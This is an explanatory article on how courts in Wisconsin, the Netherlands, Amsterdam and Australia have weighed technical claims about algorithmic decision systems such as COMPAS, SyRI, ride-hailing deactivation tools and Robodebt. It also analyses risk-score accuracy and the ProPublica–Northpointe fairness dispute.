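# How courts have assessed technical claims in algorithmic decision cases

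## What is an algorithmic decision, and how does one reach a court?

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that a person makes using its output. Governments and companies make such decisions when they calculate welfare debts, look for fraud, sentence offenders or block a driver's account. A person who objects may challenge the decision in court, where the two sides often disagree about a technical claim. A technical claim is a statement that one side asks the judge to accept about how the system works, how accurate it is, or what part people play in it. Few judges have the training to test such a claim, and often they have not seen the system.

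Four sets of cases, with rulings from 2016 to 2026, show how courts have dealt with algorithmic decisions. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis objected to a judge's use of a computer-generated score at sentencing. In the Netherlands, civil society groups challenged the law behind SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court in Amsterdam for the data behind decisions about their work. In Australia, welfare recipients brought a class action over Robodebt, an automated scheme that demanded debt repayments without a legal basis.

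### Software that decides, advises or selects

Robodebt is a clear example of software that makes decisions. The Federal Court of Australia described how it worked in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The system took a person's income from tax office records and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the period under review, a method known as income averaging. It then compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported to the welfare agency. If the figures suggested an overpayment, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the income. If the person did not answer adequately by the deadline, the system treated the averaged figure as true and sent another letter stating the debt.

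COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case, is an advisory tool that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff place, manage and treat offenders. It uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to produce scores from one to ten for pretrial risk, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin explained in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that a score estimates how likely people with a similar history are to reoffend, and does not predict what one individual will do. The judge who sentenced Loomis cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision when ruling out probation.

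SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") selected people for investigation. According to the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), public bodies such as municipalities, benefits agencies and the tax administration pooled their records for a project. A processing agency replaced names with codes and ran the records against a risk model, a set of indicators fixed in advance. Government analysts examined the decoded records of people the model had flagged. The responsible minister issued a "risk report" on anyone who seemed worth investigating. A risk report could not be the sole ground for a penalty, but it could stay on a register for two years without the person's knowledge.

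The boundaries between these types can be disputed. At Uber, software looked for signs of fraud, and two employees of a risk team had to agree before the company deactivated a driver's account, according to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*. The software's output is advice if the employees really weigh the case, but close to a decision if they approve whatever it flags. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes a clearer case at Ola, whose computers automatically deducted money from drivers when a ride counted as invalid. In the SyRI case, the claimants argued that issuing a risk report was already an automated decision. The Hague court left that point open, but held that a report significantly affects a person's private life.

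### Three sources of opacity

Opacity means that the people affected, or the court, cannot see how an output was produced. One source is secrecy. Northpointe treats COMPAS as a trade secret, confidential business information whose disclosure the law restricts, and does not reveal how it weighs the factors behind a score. The Dutch State withheld SyRI's risk model out of concern that citizens who knew the indicators could change their behavior to avoid detection.

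Complexity is another source of opacity. The Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, warned that people who use a self-learning system do not understand why it finds a link, so a public body relying on it cannot properly justify its decisions. Disclosure alone would not solve this, because the people who run the system do not understand the link either.

A system can also be opaque because nobody recorded how it worked, nobody tested it, or the records never reached the court. When Loomis's case was heard, Wisconsin had not completed a validation study of COMPAS, which would have tested the scores against what later happened to offenders in the state. The defence's expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not even know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. An order to open the software would not have helped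 with this, because there was no completed Wisconsin study to disclose. In Australia, the missing information was about the history of the Robodebt scheme. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) recounts that a Royal Commission, a public inquiry set up in 2022, brought thousands of documents to light. The claimants' lawyers lacked many of them when they settled in 2021.

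In all four sets of cases, the obstacle was secrecy or missing information, and complexity was at most a concern about the future. Robodebt's calculation relied on division. COMPAS relied largely on criminal history, and Loomis's report listed 21 questions with the answers recorded for him. The Dutch State described SyRI as a simple decision tree that awarded points for each indicator and flagged cases above a cut-off. The Amsterdam disputes concerned which criteria the companies used and who took the final decision.

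The Hague court could not check the State's description of SyRI. Based on ministers' statements to parliament, it accepted as a working assumption that the government was not yet using deep learning, a technique in which software derives its own patterns from data, but it noted that the law would allow deep learning later. In the Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. Her complaint was partly about missing information, because the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on the case.

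### Four routes into court

An algorithmic decision can reach a court through an appeal against a criminal sentence, as in the Wisconsin case of Loomis. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and received consecutive terms totaling six years' confinement and five years' supervision. He asked for a new sentencing hearing, the trial judge refused, and the state's court of appeals passed the legal question up to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. In such an appeal, the judges decide whether the defendant received due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, and whether the sentencing judge used his discretion lawfully. They can order a new hearing or let the sentence stand. The scope is narrow, and Loomis challenged only the use of his risk scores at sentencing. But a supreme court can also set conditions for later cases, and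 Wisconsin's required written cautions with every COMPAS score given to a sentencing judge.

The SyRI claimants challenged the legislation itself rather than any particular risk report. They asked The Hague District Court to test it against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The Dutch constitution allows judges to test statutes against treaty provisions that bind everyone. In such a case, the court considers whether the law as written strikes a fair balance, regardless of what happened to any one person. Interest groups could sue on behalf of the people they represent, but two individual authors who joined them could not sue because they had shown no concrete link between SyRI and their own lives. This was hard to show because the law did not require the government to tell people that it had processed their data.

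The court declared the SyRI provisions not binding on the claimants and those they represented, and the government announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal, according to ESCR-Net (2020). But the court refused to order disclosure of the model, partly because a separate administrative procedure existed for such requests.

In a **class action**, a few people sue on behalf of a large group, usually for money. The Robodebt claimants, six named applicants for about 648,000 people, argued that the government had enriched itself unjustly and had been negligent. Most class actions settle, and a judge who reviews a settlement does not rule on the technical claim. Under the Australian statute, the judge decides whether the settlement is a fair and reasonable compromise, both between the two sides and among the members of the group, and weighs the sum offered against the claimants' prospects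 at trial. The Robodebt settlement did include declarations, made with the government's consent, that debts based solely on averaged tax data were invalid. An individual test case, *Amato*, had produced a similar declaration in November 2019, also by consent.

An algorithmic decision can reach a court through a request for personal data. European law entitles people to ask an organisation what data it holds on them, and a court can enforce the request. *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) describes three such cases against Uber and Ola, brought by a group of British drivers and one Portuguese driver. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, who had won a UK Supreme Court ruling in February 2021, led the group. In two of the cases the drivers wanted evidence that they were employees. In the other, drivers were also contesting the loss of their accounts.

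A judge on this route asks whether the information counts as the applicant's personal data and whether an exception applies, and can order the company to hand it over. The request has to be specific. The EU agency Eurofound (2021) reports that the Amsterdam court rejected a demand for all the personal data Ola held because it was too general, but ordered Ola to provide anonymised passenger ratings and the information behind its earnings profiles and fraud probability scores.

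### What GDPR Articles 15 and 22 provide

The drivers relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Two of its articles matter most for algorithmic decisions.

Article 15 gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them and to its purposes for using that data. If the organisation makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Amsterdam court read this to mean the main assessment criteria and the role of each, in enough detail for a driver to check whether the decision was correct and lawful.

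Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the person has consented, or when other legislation authorises them. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person have a human intervene, state their case and contest the decision. European regulators' guidelines describe similarly significant effects as those that, for example, are lasting, change a person's circumstances or choices, or, at the extreme, exclude or discriminate against them.

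Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person genuinely takes the decision, the article does not apply, and neither does the right to an explanation of the logic. Regulators have tried to close this loophole by treating a decision as fully automated if employees merely rubber-stamp it. For human review to be meaningful, the reviewer needs the competence, information and authority to change the outcome. Gellert and colleagues point out that the law is much less clear on decisions that are largely, but not wholly, automated.

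### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact is not shown. It matters more than usual in these cases because the side that must prove something about a system often cannot examine it. Loomis had to show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that the sentencing judge had relied on an irrelevant or improper factor. COMPAS takes gender into account, but he could not show that the judge had relied on gender, so that part of his case failed.

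In The Hague, the State insisted on keeping its model secret, and this counted against it. Article 8 allows a government to interfere with private life only where this is necessary, so the State had to show adequate safeguards. It gave the judges no way to verify how the model worked, and the court ruled against it.

Dutch civil procedure also treats a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it. Uber stated that its risk team made the decisions to deactivate accounts. The drivers did not dispute this, so the court accepted it without having to examine the software. The rule can also hurt a company. When Uber did not appear in a separate case, the same court ordered it to reinstate six drivers, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*.

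Before any court was involved, Robodebt required welfare recipients to disprove the computer's figure with payslips and bank statements, sometimes from several years earlier. If they could not, the debt stood.

### The four sets of cases

The Amsterdam results below come from the first-instance rulings of March 2021. The Court of Appeal ruled on the Uber deactivations on 4 April 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ruling in investigation into Uber regarding automated individual decision-making*.

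| System | Operator | Years of use | Who sued | Technical claim in dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (*State v. Loomis*) | Wisconsin Department of Corrections, with software from Northpointe | Statewide from 2012 | Eric Loomis, a convicted defendant | That a score with a secret method is accurate enough to inform a sentence | 2016: sentence upheld; judges may consider the score, with written cautions, but may not treat it as decisive |
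| SyRI | Dutch Minister of Social Affairs and Employment | Statutory basis from 2014; five projects from 2015 | Civil society groups, with a trade union in support | That the system is a simple decision tree using validated indicators | 2020: SyRI provisions lose binding effect for breach of Article 8 |
| Uber and Ola driver systems | Uber; Ola | In use at the time of the 2021 rulings | British drivers and one Portuguese driver | Whether software alone took decisions, and whether these significantly affected drivers | 2021: court accepts that people decided Uber's deactivations; Ola must explain its automatic deductions |
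| Robodebt | Australian Department of Human Services | July 2015 to November 2019 | Six applicants for about 648,000 people | That averaged income shows what a person earned in a given fortnight | 2021: A$112 million settlement and declarations of invalidity; 2026: new settlement of up to A$548.5 million more |

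## Can a judge rely on a risk score that nobody in court can inspect?

On 13 July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a sentencing judge may consider a risk score that nobody in court can inspect, but may not let it determine the sentence. All seven justices agreed to uphold Eric Loomis's sentence without learning how COMPAS, the tool that scored him, turns a person's record into a number. The ruling therefore depends heavily on the role they thought the score had played in his sentence.

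### How the score entered the sentence

In February 2013 someone fired a gun from a car in La Crosse, Wisconsin, and prosecutors charged Loomis with five offenses as the alleged driver. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car later that night. Under his plea agreement he admitted only the fleeing and vehicle charges. The prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", a Wisconsin procedure that lets a judge consider unproven charges at sentencing. The trial judge, Scott Horne, did not believe Loomis's account and treated the shooting as a serious aggravating factor.

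Before sentencing, a corrections officer wrote a presentence report, which gives the judge background on the offender, and attached the COMPAS results. A bar chart showed Loomis at high risk on all three scores. In the same report, the Department of Corrections warned that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor still told the judge that the scores were factors in choosing the right sentence.

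At the hearing on 12 August 2013, Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Horne then ruled out probation, citing "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" as one of his reasons.

When Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, Horne described a smaller role for the score. Paragraph 106 of *State v. Loomis* quotes him as saying that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" if the report had never mentioned the tool. He explained that he had used the score to corroborate what he already thought. The justices accepted this and concluded in paragraph 105 that he had given the score "little or no weight".

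Horne made that statement in January 2015, some 17 months after the sentence and in response to a challenge to it, so it is weaker evidence than the reasons he gave at the time. The state's court of appeals had read the sentencing record differently. According to *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* by Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), the appeals judges stated that Horne had relied on COMPAS and noted that the State had stopped arguing otherwise. Still, Horne's account is believable. Loomis had 12 earlier arrests and had returned to custody while on parole at least five times. His lawyer conceded at oral argument that he would not have challenged the same sentence had Horne never mentioned COMPAS.

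### The right to accurate information

Loomis argued that due process entitles defendants to be sentenced on accurate information, so they must be able to check what the judge reads. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the trial judge had used confidential parts of a presentence report. A Wisconsin appeals court later applied the same reasoning to lesser penalties. Rosenberg compared COMPAS to a report that shows the defendant the final recommendation but withholds the findings behind it.

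The court rejected the comparison (paragraphs 53 to 56) because Loomis could see his scores and challenge them. Northpointe's published guide for practitioners explained that the scores rest largely on criminal history, and Loomis could check the 21 answers in his report against his own record. He could also argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong. Horne had the same copy of the report, so he had seen nothing that Loomis had not.

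This reasoning covers only some of the errors that can affect a score. If an officer had recorded five arrests as twelve, Loomis could have found and corrected the mistake. He could not have found a programming error or a formula that gave too much weight to arrests that never led to a conviction, nor could he have worked out how much a corrected answer would change the score. Horne and Loomis held the same copy, so neither had an advantage over the other, but the copy did not let either of them judge the formula.

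Loomis's chance to argue against the score was similarly limited. He could tell the judge about a job or a stable home, but he could not show whether the software had already taken it into account.

The 21 answers may not have been everything the software used. *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) describes a survey of 137 questions, with sections on family criminality, peers, anger and criminal attitudes. David Thompson, the defense's expert witness, testified that the risk bars depend on age at first offense, current age and criminal history. Northpointe's guide also mentions limited use of information about criminal associates and substance abuse. The federal government's lawyers later noted that the record did not show whether the report listed all the information behind the scores, but added that Loomis had not complained of being unable to get that information.

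Those lawyers also gave the fullest legal defense of the ruling, in a May 2017 brief to the US Supreme Court. In *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, Wall, Blanco and colleagues argued that *Gardner* was a death penalty case about undisclosed facts, and that Loomis had the facts. They pointed out that federal judges may receive a confidential sentencing recommendation from a probation officer, as long as the defendant can review the facts behind it. On this view, the COMPAS formula is like the officer's private reasoning.

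A judge who doubts a probation officer's recommendation can reread the same facts and form a view, but cannot check a COMPAS score the same way. The score ranks the offender against a reference group that Northpointe drew from more than 30,000 assessments, and the judge has no access to that group or to the method of comparison. Wall and colleagues conceded that a secret method could result in "a flawed actuarial approach" that a defendant cannot effectively counter with other evidence. They noted that Ohio, Indiana and Missouri had avoided this problem by developing tools whose factors and weights are public.

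### What became of the expert's testimony

Thompson was the only witness on COMPAS. He was a board-certified forensic psychologist with training in the tool and in statistics. The State did not object to his written report and called no witness of its own.

He testified that COMPAS was designed to help corrections departments plan budgets and place people in suitable programs, which they can do by sorting offenders into risk groups. He saw a "tremendous risk" that using it in sentencing would overestimate how dangerous an individual is. He compared the tool to car insurance, where insurers charge teenage boys with poor grades more because the group has more accidents, without needing to know whether a particular boy will crash. He also argued that if juries convicted 95% of defendants who went to trial, nobody would conclude that a given defendant was 95% likely to be guilty and skip the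 trial.

Horne denied the motion the same day. He agreed that risk assessments raise "legitimate issues" where they carry substantial weight, as in bail decisions, but said the assessment had not carried such weight in this case. The Supreme Court borrowed the insurance comparison in paragraph 68, and two of the warnings it required closely match Thompson's testimony. It did not accept his conclusion that sentencing judges should leave risk scores out of incarceration decisions entirely.

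The justices did not have to decide whether COMPAS was scientifically sound. Rosenberg argued that it would fail the *Daubert* test, under which a trial judge screens expert evidence by considering factors such as whether others can test the method and whether specialists accept it. The court answered in a footnote that it did not need to address the point because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. In another footnote, it wrote that it was not in a position to evaluate the reliability of the published research, which included both favorable and unfavorable studies of the tool's accuracy. The State never rebutted Thompson's evidence, and this did not hurt its case.

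### The right to an individual sentence

Wisconsin law requires a sentence to fit the particular crime and offender, and Loomis objected that COMPAS scored him on the behavior of others. The Department of Corrections acknowledged that group data can mislead, explaining that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even with no violent offense on record.

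The court agreed that a sentence resting mainly on the score would raise a due process problem. But it held that a score weighed alongside other factors gives the judge fuller information, which helps the judge tailor the sentence to the defendant. Earlier in the opinion, it had observed that the alternative is often a judge's intuition. This is a reasonable reply, because a judge who calls a defendant dangerous is also generalizing from other offenders, and usually has no record of how often such judgments were right.

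The court saw the judge's freedom to disagree with the score as the safeguard. The Department expected its staff to depart from the computed risk in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool did not register, and the justices expected judges to do the same. That works for an unusual fact, such as a disabling illness that makes violence unlikely. But when a judge who does not know the formula adjusts for an ordinary fact like unemployment, the judge cannot tell whether the adjustment corrects the score or counts the same fact twice.

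### The dispute over gender

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had held in 2010 that due process forbids sentencing a person on the basis of gender. Both sides agreed that COMPAS took gender into account but disagreed about how. In paragraph 76, the justices attributed the dispute to the tool's proprietary nature. Loomis argued that the software treated being male as a risk factor. The State replied that men and women go through the same assessment, and that the software then compares each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. Freeman lists eight such groups from Northpointe's guide, four male and four female.

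The two accounts imply opposite effects on Loomis's score. If being male adds to the score, Loomis scored higher than a woman with the same record would have. If the software ranks men only against men, his score may have been lower than it would have been in a mixed group, because men reoffend more on average. Suppose an offender's raw result is higher than those of 72% of men and 81% of men and women together. On the ten-point scale, he would score 8 when ranked against men and 9 when ranked against everyone. Wall and colleagues made the same point about Loomis.

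The court approved COMPAS's use of gender without deciding which account of it was right. It held in paragraph 83 that a tool which ignores gender would misclassify both men and women, and in paragraph 86 that COMPAS's use of gender "promotes accuracy". That reasoning makes sense if the software uses gender to predict reoffending, but it fits poorly with the State's account, in which the software ranks people only within their own gender. Under that account, a man and a woman who both score 8 can have quite different chances of reoffending, and a judge who compares their scores will miss the difference.

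The Wisconsin Supreme Court also held, more narrowly, that Loomis had not proved that Horne actually relied on gender. This is the firmer of the two holdings, though secrecy made the proof harder. The court of appeals had struggled to see why Loomis should have to explain how the gender scales differed when the company would not disclose it. Loomis did not bring an equal protection claim, which would have raised the separate question of whether a true statistical generalization about men can justify treating one man more harshly. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected such a generalization as a justification for an Oklahoma law that set a higher age for men than for women to buy weak beer.

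### What judges may do with a score

Under paragraph 98, a judge may not use a COMPAS risk score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The court reasoned that a sentence also punishes and deters, and that the risk of future crime has no bearing on how much blame a person deserves for a past one. Under paragraph 99, a judge who considers a score must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence.

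Judges may still use the score as one factor in diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether supervision would be safe, and setting its terms. These uses are hard to separate from the forbidden ones, because for many defendants, whether supervision would be safe decides whether they go to prison. Horne had listed the tools among his reasons for ruling out probation, and the court held that he had stayed within the limits. Christopher Slobogin, director of the criminal justice program at Vanderbilt Law School, told ProPublica that the opinion was one of the most sophisticated judicial treatments of risk tools. He also expected that, all else being equal, a person with a high score would be much less likely to avoid prison or receive the minimum sentence.

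Paragraph 100 requires every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to carry a written notice of the limits and of five cautions:

- Claims that COMPAS is proprietary have prevented disclosure of how it weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
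- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Users must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.
- Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing. The Department of Corrections was meant to use it for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole.

The court wanted the list of cautions to be updated as new evidence appeared. If Wisconsin completed a validation study, for example, the fourth caution could be removed or updated with the results. Horne had seen none of the five cautions when he sentenced Loomis. The court did not think this mattered, because he had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

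### Considering, relying and the refused brief

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried about the majority's wording. The court of appeals had asked whether judges may *rely* on COMPAS, while the majority wrote mostly of *considering* it and sometimes used the two words interchangeably. Citing dictionary definitions, she explained that relying on something means depending on it, while considering it means observing and weighing it. She wrote that judges may consider COMPAS, but that relying on it for the sentence would violate due process. This distinction is clear on paper but would be difficult to enforce. For example, when Horne listed his reasons for ruling out probation, he said the tools "suggest" an extremely high risk, which could describe either relying on them or considering them.

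Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but would also have required trial judges to evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, so that an appeal court had something to review. This would have been a demanding rule. She wrote in paragraph 133 that the Supreme Court itself had struggled to understand COMPAS. At oral argument the justices repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it works, and "few answers were available".

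Northpointe had asked to file an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party, on the tool's history, accuracy and effectiveness. The court refused on 11 March 2016 without giving reasons, over the dissents of Abrahamson and Justice David Prosser. "The court needed all the help it could get," Abrahamson wrote in paragraph 135. She guessed that her colleagues objected to the company's financial interest, but argued that they could have allowed for it when weighing the brief, and that the majority cited Northpointe's publications anyway.

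She was probably right that the court should have accepted the brief. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, and a brief is not testimony, so Loomis's lawyer could not have cross-examined anyone about it. But the company could have told the court whether gender entered the calculation or only the ranking, and whether the 21 answers were the full input. Either answer would have resolved a question the opinion left open, without revealing the formula's weights.

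### Whether cautions can replace inspection

Critics doubted that the written notice would do what the court wanted. Freeman argued that the justices had misapplied precedent and given defendants no actual protection. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *State v. Loomis* points out that the notice mentions studies on race without naming them or indicating how serious their findings are, so a judge learns that the score may be wrong but not how far to discount it. The comment adds that judges face pressure to use tools that many officials and scholars endorse, and that people tend to keep their own estimates close to a number they have seen, even when they know it is weak evidence, an effect psychologists call anchoring. It recommends stricter measures, such as excluding tools that keep their method secret.

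Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin cautions in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They gave 878 Americans with jury experience fifty real cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants who read the cautions changed their risk estimates and their confidence in those estimates, but not their decisions on whether to grant bail. They also became no better at identifying the defendants who had reoffended. Wording the cautions more plainly or telling participants that the machine's accuracy was low made little difference.

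When the researchers added strong graphical warnings, feedback on results and a reward for being right, participants followed the machine less often, but they mostly rejected its advice in the cases where it was closer to the truth. This supports the comment's objection. Readers of a general warning know that some scores are wrong but cannot tell which.

The participants were lay people deciding on bail, and experienced judges sentencing defendants might behave differently. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) discusses a randomized trial by Imai and colleagues in Dane County, Wisconsin, which examined how judges used a different risk score, the Public Safety Assessment. The trial did not examine the cautions from *Loomis*.

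The notice leaves out some of what judges need to know. Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024) argue in *Code is law* that the design of COMPAS trades off the interests of defendants who would not reoffend against those of future victims, and that nobody tells the judge which side it favors.

In defense of the ruling, Wall and colleagues argued that Horne used the score only to reinforce conclusions he had already reached, so any constitutional error was probably harmless. This is persuasive for Loomis's own sentence, given his record and his lawyer's concession. It is less reassuring for later defendants. Judges who follow paragraph 99, which was meant to limit the score's role, will put independent reasons on the record. Those reasons will make it very hard to show on appeal that the score was decisive, even in cases where it was.

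Wall and colleagues thought a secret score might violate due process if the defendant could not see the facts that went into it, or if it set a presumptive prison term or fed into a sentencing grid. Wisconsin's answer therefore depends on the judge being free to ignore the score.

### The US Supreme Court and later rulings

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. Wisconsin at first chose not to respond, but the justices requested a response in November 2016. They do so in perhaps 2% to 3% of cases, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS asks U.S. Solicitor General* (2017). On 6 March 2017 they also invited the federal government's views, although the United States was not a party, according to the Court's docket.

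The federal government advised the U.S. Supreme Court not to hear *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. It agreed that risk scores at sentencing raise new constitutional questions that might deserve the Court's attention one day. But it argued that the tools were recent and that only one other state supreme court, Indiana's in 2010, had ruled on a similar question. It also considered the case a poor one for deciding the issue, since nobody had established how COMPAS handled gender and the trial judge had said the score made no difference. The Court declined to hear the case in a one-line order on 26 June 2017. A refusal sets no precedent and does not mean the justices approved of the lower court's ruling.

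The question returned to state courts. In *State v. Walls*, decided the same month, the Kansas Court of Appeals found a due process violation where a trial judge had refused to let a defendant see the full risk assessment used to set the terms of his probation. Walls, unlike Loomis, could not check the answers, a distinction that Wall and colleagues had drawn. The Iowa Supreme Court declined in *State v. Guise* (2018) to decide whether using a risk score at sentencing violated due process, because the defendant had not raised the objection before the sentencing judge. In *State v. Headley* (2019), it allowed judges to consider the risk assessments in presentence reports, but again left the due process question open because the defense had raised it too late.

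## Was the risk score as accurate as the court assumed?

No Wisconsin court tested how accurate COMPAS is, and courts in other states later ruled on procedural grounds. In paragraphs 58 to 64 of *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court summarized studies from elsewhere and told judges to be cautious. Those studies and later ones suggest that COMPAS ranks people moderately well by how likely police are to rearrest them. It predicts violent crime less well, and a judge reading the opinion could not tell how often a "high risk" label is wrong.

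### The studies the court cited

The best evidence for COMPAS came from New York. Lansing (2012, *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*) followed 16,303 people who began probation outside New York City in 2009. Within two years, police had rearrested 9.1% of those with the lowest score and 64.1% of those with the highest, and the rate rose with each step in the score. But Northpointe had customized this version for New York's probationers, and Lansing tested only the score for general reoffending. The tool also substantially overestimated the risk for people in their mid-forties or older.

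Loomis relied on a 2007 review, prepared for California's corrections department, that found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. The court answered with the department's own 2010 study, which called COMPAS "a reliable instrument". In that study, the general score reached .70, the conventional standard, but the violence score did not. The 2010 study supplied some of the evidence that the 2007 review had found lacking, so the two conflict less than they seem to. *An Analysis of Prisoner Reentry and Parole Risk Using COMPAS* (Zhang, Roberts and Farabee, 2014) later reported the same .70 for 91,334 California parolees.

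On race, the court cited two studies. *The LSI-R and the Compas*, by Fass, Heilbrun and colleagues, studied 975 men released from New Jersey prisons, and ProPublica's 2016 analysis covered defendants in Broward County, Florida. The court read them as showing that COMPAS predicts better for white offenders than for Black ones.

### What .70 measures

The court never explained the .70, which is the tool's "area under the curve", or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would achieve .50 and a perfect tool 1.0. An AUC of .70 means that the tool puts seven in ten such pairs in the right order.

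The New York score had an AUC of 0.71, which does not mean it was right about 71% of people. Police rearrested only 53.8% of the people it rated high risk, so a judge who read "high risk" as "will be rearrested" would have been wrong about nearly half of them.

The court itself seems to have mixed up different measures. In footnote 32, it contrasted figures of .50 to .73 for predictive validity with "higher scores" for internal consistency and retest reliability. Internal consistency is how strongly the answers to a scale's questions correlate with each other, and retest reliability is whether a person gets the same result twice. A bathroom scale that always reads ten pounds too heavy has perfect retest reliability. If the .50 was an AUC, at least one study had found that COMPAS predicted no better than chance.

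Wisconsin officials made a similar mistake. According to the minutes of the state's Council on Offender Reentry (2017), Jared Hoy of the Department of Corrections told members that COMPAS is "correct about 70-73% of the time". That range matches the AUCs in the validation studies.

At a given AUC, a smaller share of flags are correct when the predicted event is rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) points out that many validation studies report only the AUC, and uses Broward data in which 17.3% of defendants committed a new violent offense. Suppose a tool flags half of the people who go on to commit such an offense and a fifth of the others. Among 1,000 defendants, it would flag 87 of the 173 who go on to violence and 165 of the 827 who do not, so about a third of the flags would be right. The AUC of this flag is 0.65, within the 0.64 to 0.66 range that a developer-funded statewide study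 found for violent reoffending. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported a lower share of correct flags for COMPAS, finding that only 20% of the people it had marked as likely to commit violent crimes did so.

Loomis's report rated him high risk on all three of its scores. There was reasonable evidence that the general recidivism score was accurate, but only weak evidence for the violent recidivism score. The pretrial score estimated how he would behave while awaiting trial, which no longer mattered at sentencing.

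### How ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared Broward scores with later criminal records, counting a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had such a score (the false positive rate). Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending regardless of race. ProPublica's data largely supported this, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended.

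A simplified example shows how both can be true. Two groups of 1,000 people have reoffending rates of 50% and 30%. In both groups, the score flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 120 |
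| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 = about 17% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group.

The general rule takes three steps to derive. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *C* the share of reoffenders the score catches, and *V* the share of flagged people who reoffend. In a group of *N* people, the score correctly flags *pNC*. These people make up a share *V* of everyone flagged, so the number flagged wrongly is *pNC* × (1 − *V*) / *V*. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives:

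false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*) / *V* × *C*

The formula comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which concluded that the fairness criteria cannot all hold when reoffending rates differ between groups. The only exception is a score that never flags anyone wrongly. In Broward, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. The score also flagged a larger share of the Black reoffenders, which widened the gap in false positives.

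In the example, equalizing the false positive rates would leave more reoffenders unflagged. If the first group's rate fell to 17% and 60% of its flags were still correct, only about 26% of that group's reoffenders would be flagged. The number missed would rise from 200 to 371.

A judge looking at a high score needs to know *V*, while a defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Wisconsin's required written caution mentions questions about minority offenders but does not distinguish between these two measures. Hoy told the council that later articles had "largely debunked" ProPublica's analysis. That was too strong, because a score can be equally reliable across groups and still have unequal error rates.

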